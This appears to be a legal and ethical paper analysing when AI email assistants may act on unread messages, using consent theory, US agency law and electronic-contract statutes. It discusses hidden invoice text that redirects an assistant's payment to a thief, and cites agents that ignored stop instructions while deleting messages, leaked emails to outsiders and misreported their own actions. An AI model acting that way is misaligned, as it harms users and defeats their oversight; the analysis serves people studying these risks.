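The paper uses the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that an AI agent may take without asking. An action is inside the envelope if it meets four types of condition, which the paper calls semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional. At the boundary the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing. Since an agent often has to guess whether an action meets the conditions, the paper also gives a version based on probability. An action *a* is inside the envelope if

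Pr(*a* meets all four conditions, given the evidence and the rules) ≥ α(R(*a*))

Here R(*a*) is a score for how serious the action is, and α is the required level of confidence, which never falls as seriousness rises. In an invented example, 90% confidence might be enough to renew a $10 subscription, while a $4,800 payment to a new account might require 99.9%. This is a sensible way to set limits, but it can't separate case A from case B if the assistant has the same evidence in both, because the probability is then the same and the envelope includes both payments or neither.

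In *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019) defend broad consent in medicine. They criticise the idea that only specific consent can be valid, which they call the fallacy of specific consent. For example, nobody thinks that asking a friend to order for you at a restaurant undermines your autonomy. Someone who delegates a choice needs to know how the other person will choose, what values will guide them and what that person is trying to achieve.

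By this standard, the user needs to know how the assistant decides which emails to act on, but not what is in the inbox. Few users could explain how the assistant decides. The friend in the restaurant is also unlikely to let a stranger at the next table place the order, but something like that happens in case C.

### Can people consent to emails nobody has written yet?

The email that changed the payment may not have existed when the user typed the request, so it is hard to see how anyone could have been informed about it. Medical ethicists have debated a similar problem with biobanks, which store people's samples and health information for research that nobody has planned yet. Many biobanks use broad consent. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* explains that donors agree once to the biobank's overall aims and rules, and researchers may then reuse the samples within that scope if they meet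 requirements such as ethics committee approval.

Caulfield and Árnason object that consent without specific information is not valid. *Ethics and biobanks* replies that this begs the question of what information a donor needs. If many studies carry about the same risks and benefits, general information about them may be enough for an informed decision. Broad consent also differs from blanket consent to all uses. A donor who agrees to biomedical research has not agreed to let the police or immigration authorities use the sample.

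Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. They see consent as a controlled way to set aside particular rights and obligations. If that is right, not having read the email doesn't by itself rule out consent, since a surgical patient doesn't know about every cut in advance either. The answer depends on which protections the user gave up. By asking the assistant to pay what they owed, the user gave up control over which payments went out when, but not their protection against theft.

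These replies show that people can consent to things they know only in outline, but the replies apply less well to inboxes than to biobanks. *Ethics and biobanks* relies on the studies having similar risks. The risks of acting on emails vary widely, because one email may lead to a routine payment and another to an empty bank account, and some senders are trying to empty the account. Users therefore learn little about what they could lose from general information about "acting on emails", unless something else limits the loss.

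Biobanks also have safeguards that an inbox lacks. According to *Participatory Disease Surveillance Systems*, broad consent is considered acceptable only if an ethics committee or other competent body approves each new study and participants can withdraw at any time. No such body reviews an email before the assistant acts on it.

*Dynamic consent* describes a compromise called meta consent, which would let donors decide in advance which kinds of research they want to be asked about. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something similar for AI agents. Some of the 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, putting off most of the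 decisions they could have made in advance. They might have chosen "ask" less often in real life, since the experiment covered only a simulated day of 18 actions. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that someone who types a broad request has already decided what it allows.

Sheehan and colleagues think researchers, not donors, should decide what choices to offer, because research is a shared project that suffers when participants change the terms midway. They contrast research with a sandwich shop, where customers can pick any filling they like. An inbox is more like the sandwich shop, because the money belongs to the user and no public project suffers if they want narrower terms. This part of the case for broad consent therefore doesn't apply to assistants.

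### Accepting a risk without choosing the loss

Someone who walks home late at night accepts a small risk of being robbed, but that doesn't mean they consent to being robbed. Similarly, a user can accept the risk that an assistant will make errors without consenting to the errors themselves. Suppose an assistant sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong place, and its user knows this. After 1,000 payments, the chance that at least one has gone to the wrong place is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The user may well have decided that the time saved is worth an occasional loss.

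Even so, users who choose an arrangement with a known failure rate have not chosen the payments that go wrong, because each one defeats the purpose of the task.

A user who accepts the risk can't complain about having been exposed to it, and if the developer described it honestly, it may be fair for the user to bear some of the loss. The law can go further. Coyle notes in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that in the UK a payment may count as legally authorised even though the user exercised no meaningful judgment over it.

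How much responsibility the user takes on also depends on what the developer did. Dougherty borrows an example from Scanlon in which officials dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian is hurt taking a shortcut through the site. Whether choosing the shortcut makes the pedestrian responsible for the injury depends partly on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took reasonable steps to reduce the danger and warned the public. Similarly, a user who accepts that an assistant makes mistakes has not excused the developer from taking ordinary precautions against well-known frauds.

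Accepting that an assistant may do a job badly is also different from accepting that it may do other jobs. In case B it tries to pay a bill and fails, while in case D it buys something. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* seem to have drawn the same distinction, since they regretted unauthorised actions but not incorrect output.

### Consent over many steps

Consenting to a goal doesn't mean consenting to every way of reaching it. Suppose the supplier starts taking payment only through an online portal. To pay the bill, the assistant has to open an account there, which requires accepting terms that include a yearly fee. Each step makes sense given the one before, but the assistant has ended up buying something, much as it does in case D.

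*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems keep their limits in place when an agent changes its plan. It also recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for. An assistant with permission to open accounts may still have no reason to think the user wanted a particular one.

Failed steps can also raise questions about consent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed such problems. In one example, an agent trying to book a restaurant gives the user's address to one provider, fails to get a table and tries elsewhere. The first provider still has the address. The paper argues that existing consent mechanisms, which treat consent as a single event, don't suit tasks with so many fallbacks and retries.

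The user may also want to withdraw consent partway through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be unable to give up the right to revoke consent to a bodily intrusion, even if they are free to let others decide things for them. But withdrawal only helps if the agent stops. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

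Jenkins and colleagues warn that when one agent has passed work to another, the second may go on acting as if the user still consented. In case D, for example, the assistant might accept the upgrade through the supplier's own sales agent. If the user stops the assistant five minutes later, the sales agent may still send the bill.

Not every commitment has to be reversible. Sheehan and colleagues point out that airline passengers can't ordinarily withdraw their consent to a flight once the plane has begun to taxi. That is fair because passengers know this before they board. But a user who hands an inbox to an assistant may not know which steps can't be undone, or when the assistant will reach them.

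### Other people's consent

A user can waive their own rights, but not other people's. O'Neill gives the example of a young person who tests positive for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. The result also shows that one of their parents, who never agreed to a test, will develop it. An inbox also contains other people's information. If hidden text makes the assistant forward a colleague's medical note to a stranger, the consent the user gave by saying "clear my inbox" does not make that acceptable to the colleague.

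Asking everyone for consent would be impractical. O'Neill observes that if relatives had to consent to genetic tests, they could prevent people from learning about their own health. An assistant that needed permission from everyone mentioned in an inbox could hardly open it. *Delegation Rights* proposes extra confirmation for messages and transactions that materially affect third parties. Because the colleague still has no say, this could help them only if the user considers the colleague's interests before approving.

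### When advance consent covers an unseen trigger

A user can plausibly consent in advance to an action prompted by content they never read if they have named the kind of action, capped the loss, limited the sources the assistant may act on, and kept a way to withdraw consent.

Naming the kind of action defines what the user has consented to. "Pay our suppliers' invoices" rules out an upgrade that "take whatever action is needed" would allow. With a spending limit, the user also knows the most they could lose, even though they can't know what the emails will say. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, describes a digital credential that could show merchants that an agent may spend up to €100 on someone's behalf. The limit should apply to the total as well as to each payment, since 100 payments of $4,800 would all pass a limit of $5,000 per payment.

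The user also needs to know what kinds of sources the assistant will rely on, so they can judge how far to trust them. The assistant must be able to check that a message really comes from such a source, and the sender's name is not enough. As for withdrawal, *Delegation Rights* argues that users should know how long an assistant's access lasts and be able to end it without closing the underlying account. Users also need to know which steps they can't undo.

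Suppose the user had written: "Until the end of the month, pay invoices from our existing suppliers, up to $5,000 each and $10,000 in total. Use the accounts on file, or new ones that a supplier has entered in our supplier portal." The assistant would then have no authority to pay the new accounts in cases A, B and C, because the details came from an email or an invoice. It would have no authority to accept the upgrade in case D either. The drawback is that the genuine supplier in case A might wait a few days longer for its money.

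If a thief broke into the portal and changed an account number, a payment to the new account would be within the terms the user set. The user could not complain that the assistant had exceeded its permission, even though they never agreed to pay a thief.

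## What does agency law say when the agent read something the principal did not?

Merchants and landowners have long had other people read letters and make bargains for them, and courts had to decide when those bargains were binding. The rules the courts developed make up agency law, under which one person (the agent) can change the legal position of another (the principal). In the United States, state courts make most of this law. The standard guide is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which judges often follow although it doesn't bind them.

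An agency relationship begins when a principal shows that they want someone to act for them, under their control, and that person agrees. The principal can then owe money on a contract they didn't know existed. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a set of teaching materials, acknowledges that this seems unfair but justifies it on the grounds that the principal chose to set up the relationship. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, adds that agency law stops people who act through others from escaping the consequences of their choices.

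The drafters wrote these rules for people, and scholars disagree about how useful they are for software. To start with the human case, suppose the owner of a small firm tells a human secretary, "Clear my inbox and pay what we owe."

### What the secretary may do

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do something if, when they act, they reasonably believe from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants it done. Section 2.02 extends this authority to whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. For example, someone asked to drive a package across the country may buy fuel on the principal's account.

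*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives a less obvious example. At 3 p.m. a boss hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although two other services would have cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose the $150 courier, because the boss stressed the urgency and never mentioned price.

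In one Open Casebook example, a shop owner gives an employee five dollars for a cup of coffee, and the employee buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the owner's account, probably without authority. In another, the employee reads in a trade magazine that owners like their staff to bring them coffee, so the employee buys a $5 cup and has the owner billed. This purchase is much more sensible, but the employee probably lacks authority for it too, because the idea came from the magazine rather than the owner.

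The secretary may therefore use what they read to work out how to carry out the owner's request, but not to add to it. In case A, the supplier's email contains the new account details for a payment the owner already wanted to make, so the secretary has authority to pay that account. The hidden text in case C is more like the magazine, since it is a stranger's idea of what the secretary should do. Section 8.09 requires agents to obey lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal has designated, and the thief is not one of them.

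In case B, the secretary could have actual authority to make a payment that goes to a thief, because that authority depends on what the secretary reasonably believed. Believing the message may have been reasonable if the impostor had taken over the supplier's real email account, but probably wasn't if the address was misspelled and the message demanded secrecy. The firm has lost $4,800 either way, but the difference matters to the secretary because agents can be liable to their principals for exceeding their authority. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of an agent who may spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150, and would have to cover the extra $50.

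A Nebraska case from 2009, *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, resembles case D. Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for years. When she entered a nursing home, he signed its admission papers without reading them or discussing them with her. One was an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court, which by its own terms was not required for admission. After she died, he sued the home for negligence, and the home tried to enforce the agreement. The state's supreme court held that he had authority to sign the papers required for admission, but not the arbitration agreement. The paid upgrade in case D is also optional, so authority to pay the supplier's bill would not cover it.

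A secretary can also lose authority by reading something. Under section 3.09, actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the inbox in case B also contains a warning from the bank that criminals are impersonating this supplier. A secretary who has read the warning no longer has authority to pay the new account, even though the owner has seen neither message.

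### What the supplier may believe

Outsiders usually can't see what a principal has told an agent. Section 2.03 protects them through apparent authority, which lets an agent bind the principal without actual authority. The outsider must reasonably believe that the agent is authorised, and that belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did, not just to the agent's own assurance.

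Whether the owner is bound can therefore depend on who makes the claim. The thief in case C wrote the hidden order himself, so he can't reasonably believe that the owner authorised the payment. The impostor in case B can't reasonably believe it either, because the impostor knows that the owner means to pay someone else.

The supplier in case D is honest, but it still has to point to something the owner did. Its argument would be good if the owner had introduced the secretary as the person in charge of purchasing, or had paid without complaint for earlier upgrades that the secretary accepted, but weak if the secretary had only ever paid invoices. In *Koricic*, the nursing home had the burden of proving that the son had authority, so the supplier would probably have to prove that the secretary did.

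Private limits don't necessarily protect the owner, because under section 3.11 apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If the owner tells the secretary on Monday to stop accepting upgrades and the secretary accepts one on Tuesday, the supplier may still hold the firm to the deal if it had good reason to think the secretary could accept it and didn't know about Monday's conversation. A user who changes a spending limit in an assistant's settings is in much the same position, since suppliers don't see the settings.

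Section 2.05 can make the owner liable even without such words or conduct. It applies when an outsider justifiably relies on a transaction they believe to be on the owner's account, and the owner either carelessly caused that belief or knew about it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. An owner who notices the upgrade confirmation but ignores it while the supplier spends money setting up the upgrade could be liable on this basis.

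This last rule may suit AI assistants better than apparent authority does. When an assistant clicks "accept" in the user's account, the supplier may think the user clicked. The supplier then lacks the belief section 2.03 requires, that someone else was authorised to act for the user, but has the belief section 2.05 requires, that the transaction is on the user's account. Riedl and Desai discuss a related "disclosure problem". Agency law gives human agents reasons to reveal whom they represent, so that outsiders can decide whether to deal with that person, but computer scientists' standard model of an agent doesn't include the outsider.

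### Approving the action afterwards

A principal can also accept an unauthorised act after it has happened, which is called ratification. Section 4.01 of the Restatement, as the American Law Institute quotes it, gives the act the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts. Their consent must also identify the conduct they are accepting, so open-ended approval doesn't count.

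In one case DeMott describes, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer that had paid the settlement then argued that the client had ratified it by taking the fund's money. The court would not assume this without looking further into the facts, since the client had signed nothing stating that accepting the money would ratify the settlement.

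Suppose the secretary leaves a note saying "Paid supplier, $4,800", and the owner replies "Great, thanks". In case B, the owner has not ratified the payment, because the note doesn't say that the money went to an impostor. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events. In case D, a note giving the upgrade's price and terms would tell the owner enough. If the owner then kept using the upgrade, a court could infer consent, because keeping a benefit can be evidence of approval. Whether a user's later approval has any legal effect therefore depends partly on what the assistant reported.

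*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, warns that AI companies could make users approve actions after the fact and then attribute any harm to the user's own decision. The requirement that users know what they are approving offers some protection, since clicking "approve all" under a list of 40 vague entries would hardly count as informed consent to each one.

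Ratification can be unfair to the other side too. DeMott compares it to a financial option, because a principal can wait to see how prices move before deciding whether to accept the deal. An unscrupulous user could let an assistant accept offers, keep the deals that turn out well and disown the rest as unauthorised. Desai and Riedl point out that if principals could always do this, nobody could rely on an agent's word. Apparent authority limits the tactic, since a user who has paid for several of the assistant's deals will find it hard to disown the next one.

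### When the agent's knowledge counts as the principal's

If the secretary had authority, "I never saw that email" is often no defence for the owner when both are human. Under section 5.03, a principal can be treated as having notice of a fact that their agent "knows or has reason to know", which lawyers call imputed knowledge. According to the American Law Institute, a federal appeals court has called the general rule axiomatic.

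DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of an art collector, Isabella, who hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Before the sale is complete, Bernard learns that Maisie has a lien on the land, meaning a claim on it as security. The lien is not in the public records, and Bernard doesn't tell Isabella about it. Because Bernard knew, the law treats Isabella as if she knew too, so she takes the land subject to Maisie's claim.

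In a second example, Bernard sells one of Isabella's paintings as a Vermeer. He knows it is a forgery, but she doesn't. The buyer can still sue her for fraud. Fraud requires a false statement by someone who knows it is false, and the law attributes both Bernard's statement and his knowledge to Isabella.

DeMott's main justification is that principals and agents may both prefer the principal not to know. Bernard gets paid only if the sale goes through, and Isabella may have hinted that she would rather not hear about forgeries. Maisie could hardly prove such an understanding. If the law imputes Bernard's knowledge to Isabella, Maisie doesn't have to prove it, and Isabella gains nothing by telling Bernard to keep bad news to himself. The same reasoning would apply to users who want an assistant to get results and would rather not hear how.

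An agent also can't protect the principal by refusing to look closely. In another of DeMott's examples, a seller's agent called Dora sees small piles of sawdust around a building and knows they suggest termites, but doesn't investigate. Dora has reason to know about the termites, so the seller does too. In case B, the unpaid supplier could likewise point to a misspelled sender's address to argue that the firm should have known the email was false.

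The rule attributes knowledge of facts to the owner, but not agreement. In case A, if the secretary read the email about the new account but paid the old one by mistake, the owner could not tell the supplier that nobody had informed the firm. In case D, the owner counts as knowing the upgrade's price and cancellation date. That knowledge would matter if the deal bound the owner, but it doesn't show that the secretary had authority to make the deal.

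### What would an assistant count as knowing?

If the same rule applied to an AI assistant, the user could count as knowing more than they would through a secretary. A secretary can't see the hidden text in case C, but the assistant processes it with the rest of the invoice. The user would then have notice of an instruction that nobody in the office could see. This would make no difference against the thief, but it might matter in a dispute with an innocent bank or supplier.

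It is also unclear how much of the assistant's knowledge would count as the user's. DeMott reports that American courts mostly don't care where an agent learned a fact, as long as it is material to the agent's duties. English courts have been more cautious. In an 1884 case, a company's secretary learned at a family gathering on the day of a relative's funeral that someone had a claim over some of its shares. The court refused to treat the company as knowing this, because he had not been there on company business.

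The American approach would give strange results for a language model, since a user can't sensibly count as knowing all the text it was trained on. The English approach seems better here, because it would cover the emails the assistant read for this user and leave out the training data. American law does make an exception for confidential information. A lawyer's knowledge doesn't pass to one client if sharing it would breach a duty to another. The law would need a similar exception for an assistant that reads thousands of customers' inboxes.

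Another exception covers disloyal agents. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes it as applying when an agent learns something while acting entirely against the principal's interests. If a thief had bribed the secretary to send the $4,800 elsewhere, the owner would not ordinarily count as knowing about the theft. Under section 5.04, however, the principal still counts as knowing when that is necessary to protect an outsider who dealt with the principal in good faith.

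The assistant in case C behaves rather like the bribed secretary, but nobody has bribed it. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, call this "third-party capture". Human agents serve outsiders for money or convenience, whereas an assistant can do so just because its training rewards it for following the instructions it reads. In one test they cite, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than their owner described the request as urgent.

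Section 5.04 applies to agents who intend to act only for themselves or for someone else, and it is doubtful that software intends anything. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that the law presume AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This would not require deciding that a program has a mind or is a legal person. Desai and Riedl object that describing software as having intentions encourages people to credit it with human abilities, and could lead to legal personhood that shields the people behind it.

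Courts could avoid the problem for this exception by asking whose purpose the action served. In case B the assistant was still trying to pay the supplier, so the exception would not apply. In case C the payment had nothing to do with the user's task and served only the thief, so the exception would apply.

### Tool or agent?

Under the Restatement, the assistant can't be an agent, although the argument so far has assumed it could be, because the definition requires two persons who both agree to the relationship. The official commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, likewise states that a program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary.

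On this view, the user acts through the assistant much as they would through a telephone. Even human agents sometimes count as instruments. In DeMott's example, Isabella knows the Vermeer is forged and lets Bernard, who doesn't, describe it to the buyer as genuine. She is responsible because she used him to mislead the buyer, as if she had handed over a catalogue she knew was wrong.

The two views lead to different questions in the four cases:

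| Case | If the assistant is a tool | If the rules for human agents applied |
|---|---|---|
| A: real new account | The user paid the supplier | The assistant had authority, and the user has notice of the new account |
| B: impostor's account | The user paid the wrong person by mistake | Authority depends on whether it was reasonable to believe the email, and warning signs count against the user |
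| C: hidden text | Either the user's tool malfunctioned or the thief misused it | The assistant had no authority, and the thief can't claim apparent authority |
| D: upgrade | The user's software said yes, so the question is whether that counts as the user's acceptance | The assistant had no actual authority, so the supplier must show apparent authority or another basis for holding the user to the deal |

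The tool view works well for case A, where nothing has gone wrong, but less well for case C. If a burglar orders goods on someone's phone, nobody thinks the owner ordered them. In case C, however, the user started the assistant and the thief only redirected it, so both were using the tool.

In case D, the tool view may be worse for the user because a tool has no authority to exceed. The user can't argue that the assistant went beyond what they allowed, and has to rely on ordinary contract law. Under the agent view, the supplier must at least show why it was entitled to trust the assistant.

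On the question of knowledge, the positions are reversed. If the assistant is only a tool, like a telephone, it has no knowledge for the law to attribute to the user. Someone who replaced a secretary with software could then truthfully say "I never saw it" and would not be treated in law as knowing what it said. A court might avoid this result by holding that an email delivered to the user's inbox has reached the user, whether or not anyone reads it. That reasoning is less convincing for a web page the assistant happened to visit.

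Users would therefore do best if they could treat the assistant as an agent on questions of authority and as a tool on questions of knowledge. DeMott's reasoning suggests that they shouldn't be able to. People who benefit from having someone else read for them shouldn't be better off because the reader didn't tell them what it read, and it is hard to see why a program should be different. The rule on knowledge seems worth extending to assistants, at least for what they read while doing the user's task, even if the rest of agency law doesn't apply.

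### Can agency law control software?

Agency law also gives agents reasons to behave well. A human secretary who accepts an upgrade without any authority may be personally liable for the deal. An AI assistant can't itself be held liable, so the supplier in case D must hold the user to the deal, find someone else to sue or bear the loss.

Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that agency law and the economics of delegation identify the right problems, such as agents who know more than their principals and agents with divided loyalties. But he doubts that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents more visible and allow people to assign liability.

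Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to do both. For example, an assistant can usually buy something only if the seller's system accepts its request, and that system can refuse requests that lack the right permission. They say such limits are arguably a stronger check than a human agent's fear of being sued. These limits could stop the upgrade in case D by requiring the user's approval for any new purchase. They would help less in case B, where the assistant has permission to pay the supplier but is wrong about who the supplier is.

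Riedl and Desai see a close parallel between how agency law and AI development handle authority. Neither a principal nor a programmer can list everything an agent should and shouldn't do. Lawyers fill the gaps with implied authority, and AI developers with "value alignment", training a system to act in line with human values even when its instructions are incomplete. But developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which doesn't guarantee loyalty. If a user asks for an item under $500, an assistant might find it at $425 and at $450, then buy the $450 one because its developer has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai want developers to train for loyalty and disclosure too.

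Scholars disagree about whether an assistant can keep its user informed. Desai and Riedl think that developers can require software to pass on information, and that it has much less room to disobey than a human has. Cheong and colleagues reply that an assistant can't reliably report what it did or why. They cite an AI agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names, when it had removed them from one file but still had them in its working context. Both sides may be right about different kinds of information. The software around a model can record which emails it opened and which account it paid without relying on the model's own report. It is much harder to explain why the model treated one of those emails as true.

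### Whose agent would it be?

Cheong and colleagues make the more basic objection that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while an assistant's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer that built the product and the user. Each controls part of the system, and the user can't see or change most of it. So even if a program could be an agent, it would be hard to say whose agent it was.

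*Agents Aren't Agents* shows how the roles can change. A traveller who tells an airline's AI agent to book a cheap flight is at best a third party, because the software acts for the airline. But if an invented literary agency, LitAI, uses AI to pitch new authors' books to publishers, LitAI would be the author's agent, and the software would do the agency's work.

In the inbox case, this would make the company that provides the assistant the user's agent. A company can agree to act for someone, owe them loyalty and pay damages, none of which a program can do. The user would also have someone to sue if the assistant went beyond its authority. But companies write their own terms of service. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that courts generally let the parties reduce an agent's duties by contract if the principal consents, and users of large platforms have little power to negotiate.

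For that consent to be valid, section 8.06 requires the agent to act in good faith and disclose the material facts. The consent must also concern either a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction that the principal could reasonably expect. A clause saying that the provider "may consider its partners' interests" would probably be too vague. If the provider earned an undisclosed commission on the upgrade in case D, it would have breached its duty of loyalty, whether or not the user had to pay the supplier.

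## Who is bound by the contract, and who bears the loss on a payment?

A court can hold a user to a contract their AI assistant made without deciding whether the assistant is an agent. Nearly every American state has a statute on contracts made by computer, and its drafters regarded software as the tool of whoever uses it. Payments fall under separate rules, which mostly concern the user and the bank. The user in the inbox example could therefore owe a supplier for an upgrade they never saw but get a refund for a payment that went to a thief.

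### Contracts that no human reviewed

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act dates from 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without review by a person. An AI assistant easily fits that definition. Despite the name, the official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, not as an agent in the sense of agency law.

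Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which according to the comments includes acts of the person's electronic agent. The other side can prove attribution in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. In case D, where the assistant accepts a paid upgrade, the supplier could show that the acceptance came from the user's account after a successful login.

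Even when a message is shown to be the user's, what it committed them to depends, under Section 9, on the context and any agreement between the parties. If the assistant had replied "Sounds useful, tell me more", the reply would have been the user's, but the user wouldn't have accepted anything.

Section 14 largely rules out the user's most natural defence, that they never saw the offer. The parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, such as a salesperson who reads the assistant's acceptance. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act has a similar effect, as long as the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

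Section 14 removes only one objection to the contract, so the supplier must still show an offer and an acceptance. Courts generally judge these by how things would have looked to a reasonable person in the other party's position, and an acceptance sent from the user's account in the user's name usually looks genuine.

Users might also argue that the drafters had simpler software in mind, but this probably won't get many of them out of a contract. The drafters assumed in the comments that an electronic agent works within preset programming. But they also mentioned that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition to fit, so they seem to have invited courts to bring new software within the Act.

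The answer is less clear when hidden text makes an assistant order goods from an innocent shop for delivery to a thief. If the thief had stolen the user's password and placed the order, the order would not be the user's act. Here the user's assistant placed it, and the shop had no way to know why. The Act has no rule for a tool that follows instructions from two people.

### Undoing a mistake

Someone who types 11 instead of 1 into an online order form may be able to cancel under section 10 if they were dealing with another party's electronic agent and it gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also tell the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and not have benefited from it. The seller can't remove this right by contract.

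It is doubtful whether the right covers a mistake by the user's own assistant. The section refers to an error "made by the individual", and "individual" ordinarily means a human being. In case D, the user typed exactly what they meant, and the assistant made the mistake. The user could reply that if section 9 makes the assistant's acceptance their act, the assistant's error should be theirs too. It would be odd for the law to attribute the purchase to the user but not the mistake that led to it.

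That reply is fair but may not be enough, because many shops show a confirmation page before taking an order, and an assistant can click through it. The shop has then arguably provided the chance to correct errors that section 10 requires, even though no human saw the page. If a salesperson handled the order, the user wasn't dealing with an electronic agent. No reported American decision settles whether section 10 protects users from their own assistants.

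When section 10 doesn't apply, the user has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of contract law, a person who was mistaken about a basic assumption can sometimes cancel a contract if the other party had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. But they can't cancel if they bore the risk of the mistake, as people do when they go ahead knowing that their knowledge is limited. A supplier would say that this describes anyone who has an assistant answer emails they haven't read.

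The user could answer that they asked the assistant to pay existing bills and did not knowingly risk incurring new ones. That answer is stronger if the user gave a narrow instruction than if they typed "take whatever action is needed".

### When the other side should have known

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under the Model Law, the parties can agree on who an automated system's actions are attributed to. If they haven't agreed, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system. A surprising result alone does not prevent attribution.

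The Model Law has a separate rule for unexpected actions, which the American statute does not. Even if an action is the user's, the other party may not rely on it if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. This is close to the American rule on mistake, but it depends on what the user could have expected of the system rather than what they believed about the deal.

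This seems a sensible way to handle case D. The supplier has little reason to suspect anything if the upgrade costs $40 a month, but should wonder if it costs $40,000 and a customer whose largest previous order was $4,800 accepts two seconds after the offer. In the Davos affair, the organisers might have been expected to ask whether a tiny startup meant to buy a 24,000-franc sponsorship. Whether they should have known that its founder hadn't agreed depends on what they knew about who was writing to them.

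### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade?

Showing that the other party knew about a mistake is harder when that party was also using software. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set prices automatically. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the flow of market prices. B2C2's program then sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate, to customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

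Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 must have known. But no one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority held that the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, from when the program is written until the contract is formed. B2C2's programmer had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price in case market data ran out, not to exploit anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood.

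Lord Mance dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and that anyone who saw a price 250 times the market rate would have known at once that something had gone wrong.

The majority's approach is hard to apply to an AI assistant. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same response), so the programmer's thinking was a reasonable guide to what it did. Nobody at the company that trained an assistant decided how it would answer a particular supplier, and the user didn't write the program. Lord Mance's question doesn't depend on finding the right programmer, so it is easier to apply to systems that learn.

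The majority's test could still apply to a dishonest seller. If a supplier worded its offers in a way it knew would lead assistants to accept by mistake, its staff would have the relevant knowledge, and it wouldn't matter that software sent the emails.

### Does the user still owe the supplier?

In case B, the assistant pays $4,800 to an impostor who sent false bank details. Paying an impostor doesn't ordinarily settle the debt to the real supplier, so the user may have to pay again. American courts have sometimes split or shifted this loss according to who could have prevented it.

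In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), a buyer of used trucks sent $570,000 to fraudsters after receiving emails with new bank details. A federal court in Florida left the loss with the buyer, which had received conflicting instructions and could have checked them with the seller. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker broke into the seller's email account, and the buyer paid the hacker about $736,000 for 20 cars. A federal appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether either side had failed to take reasonable care.

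An unpaid supplier could use the same reasoning against a user with an assistant. A phone call would have exposed the fraud, and the user had set up a system in which nobody would call. But if the impostor wrote from the supplier's real account because the supplier had a weak password, the user has a good argument that the supplier should bear at least part of the $4,800.

### When is a payment unauthorised?

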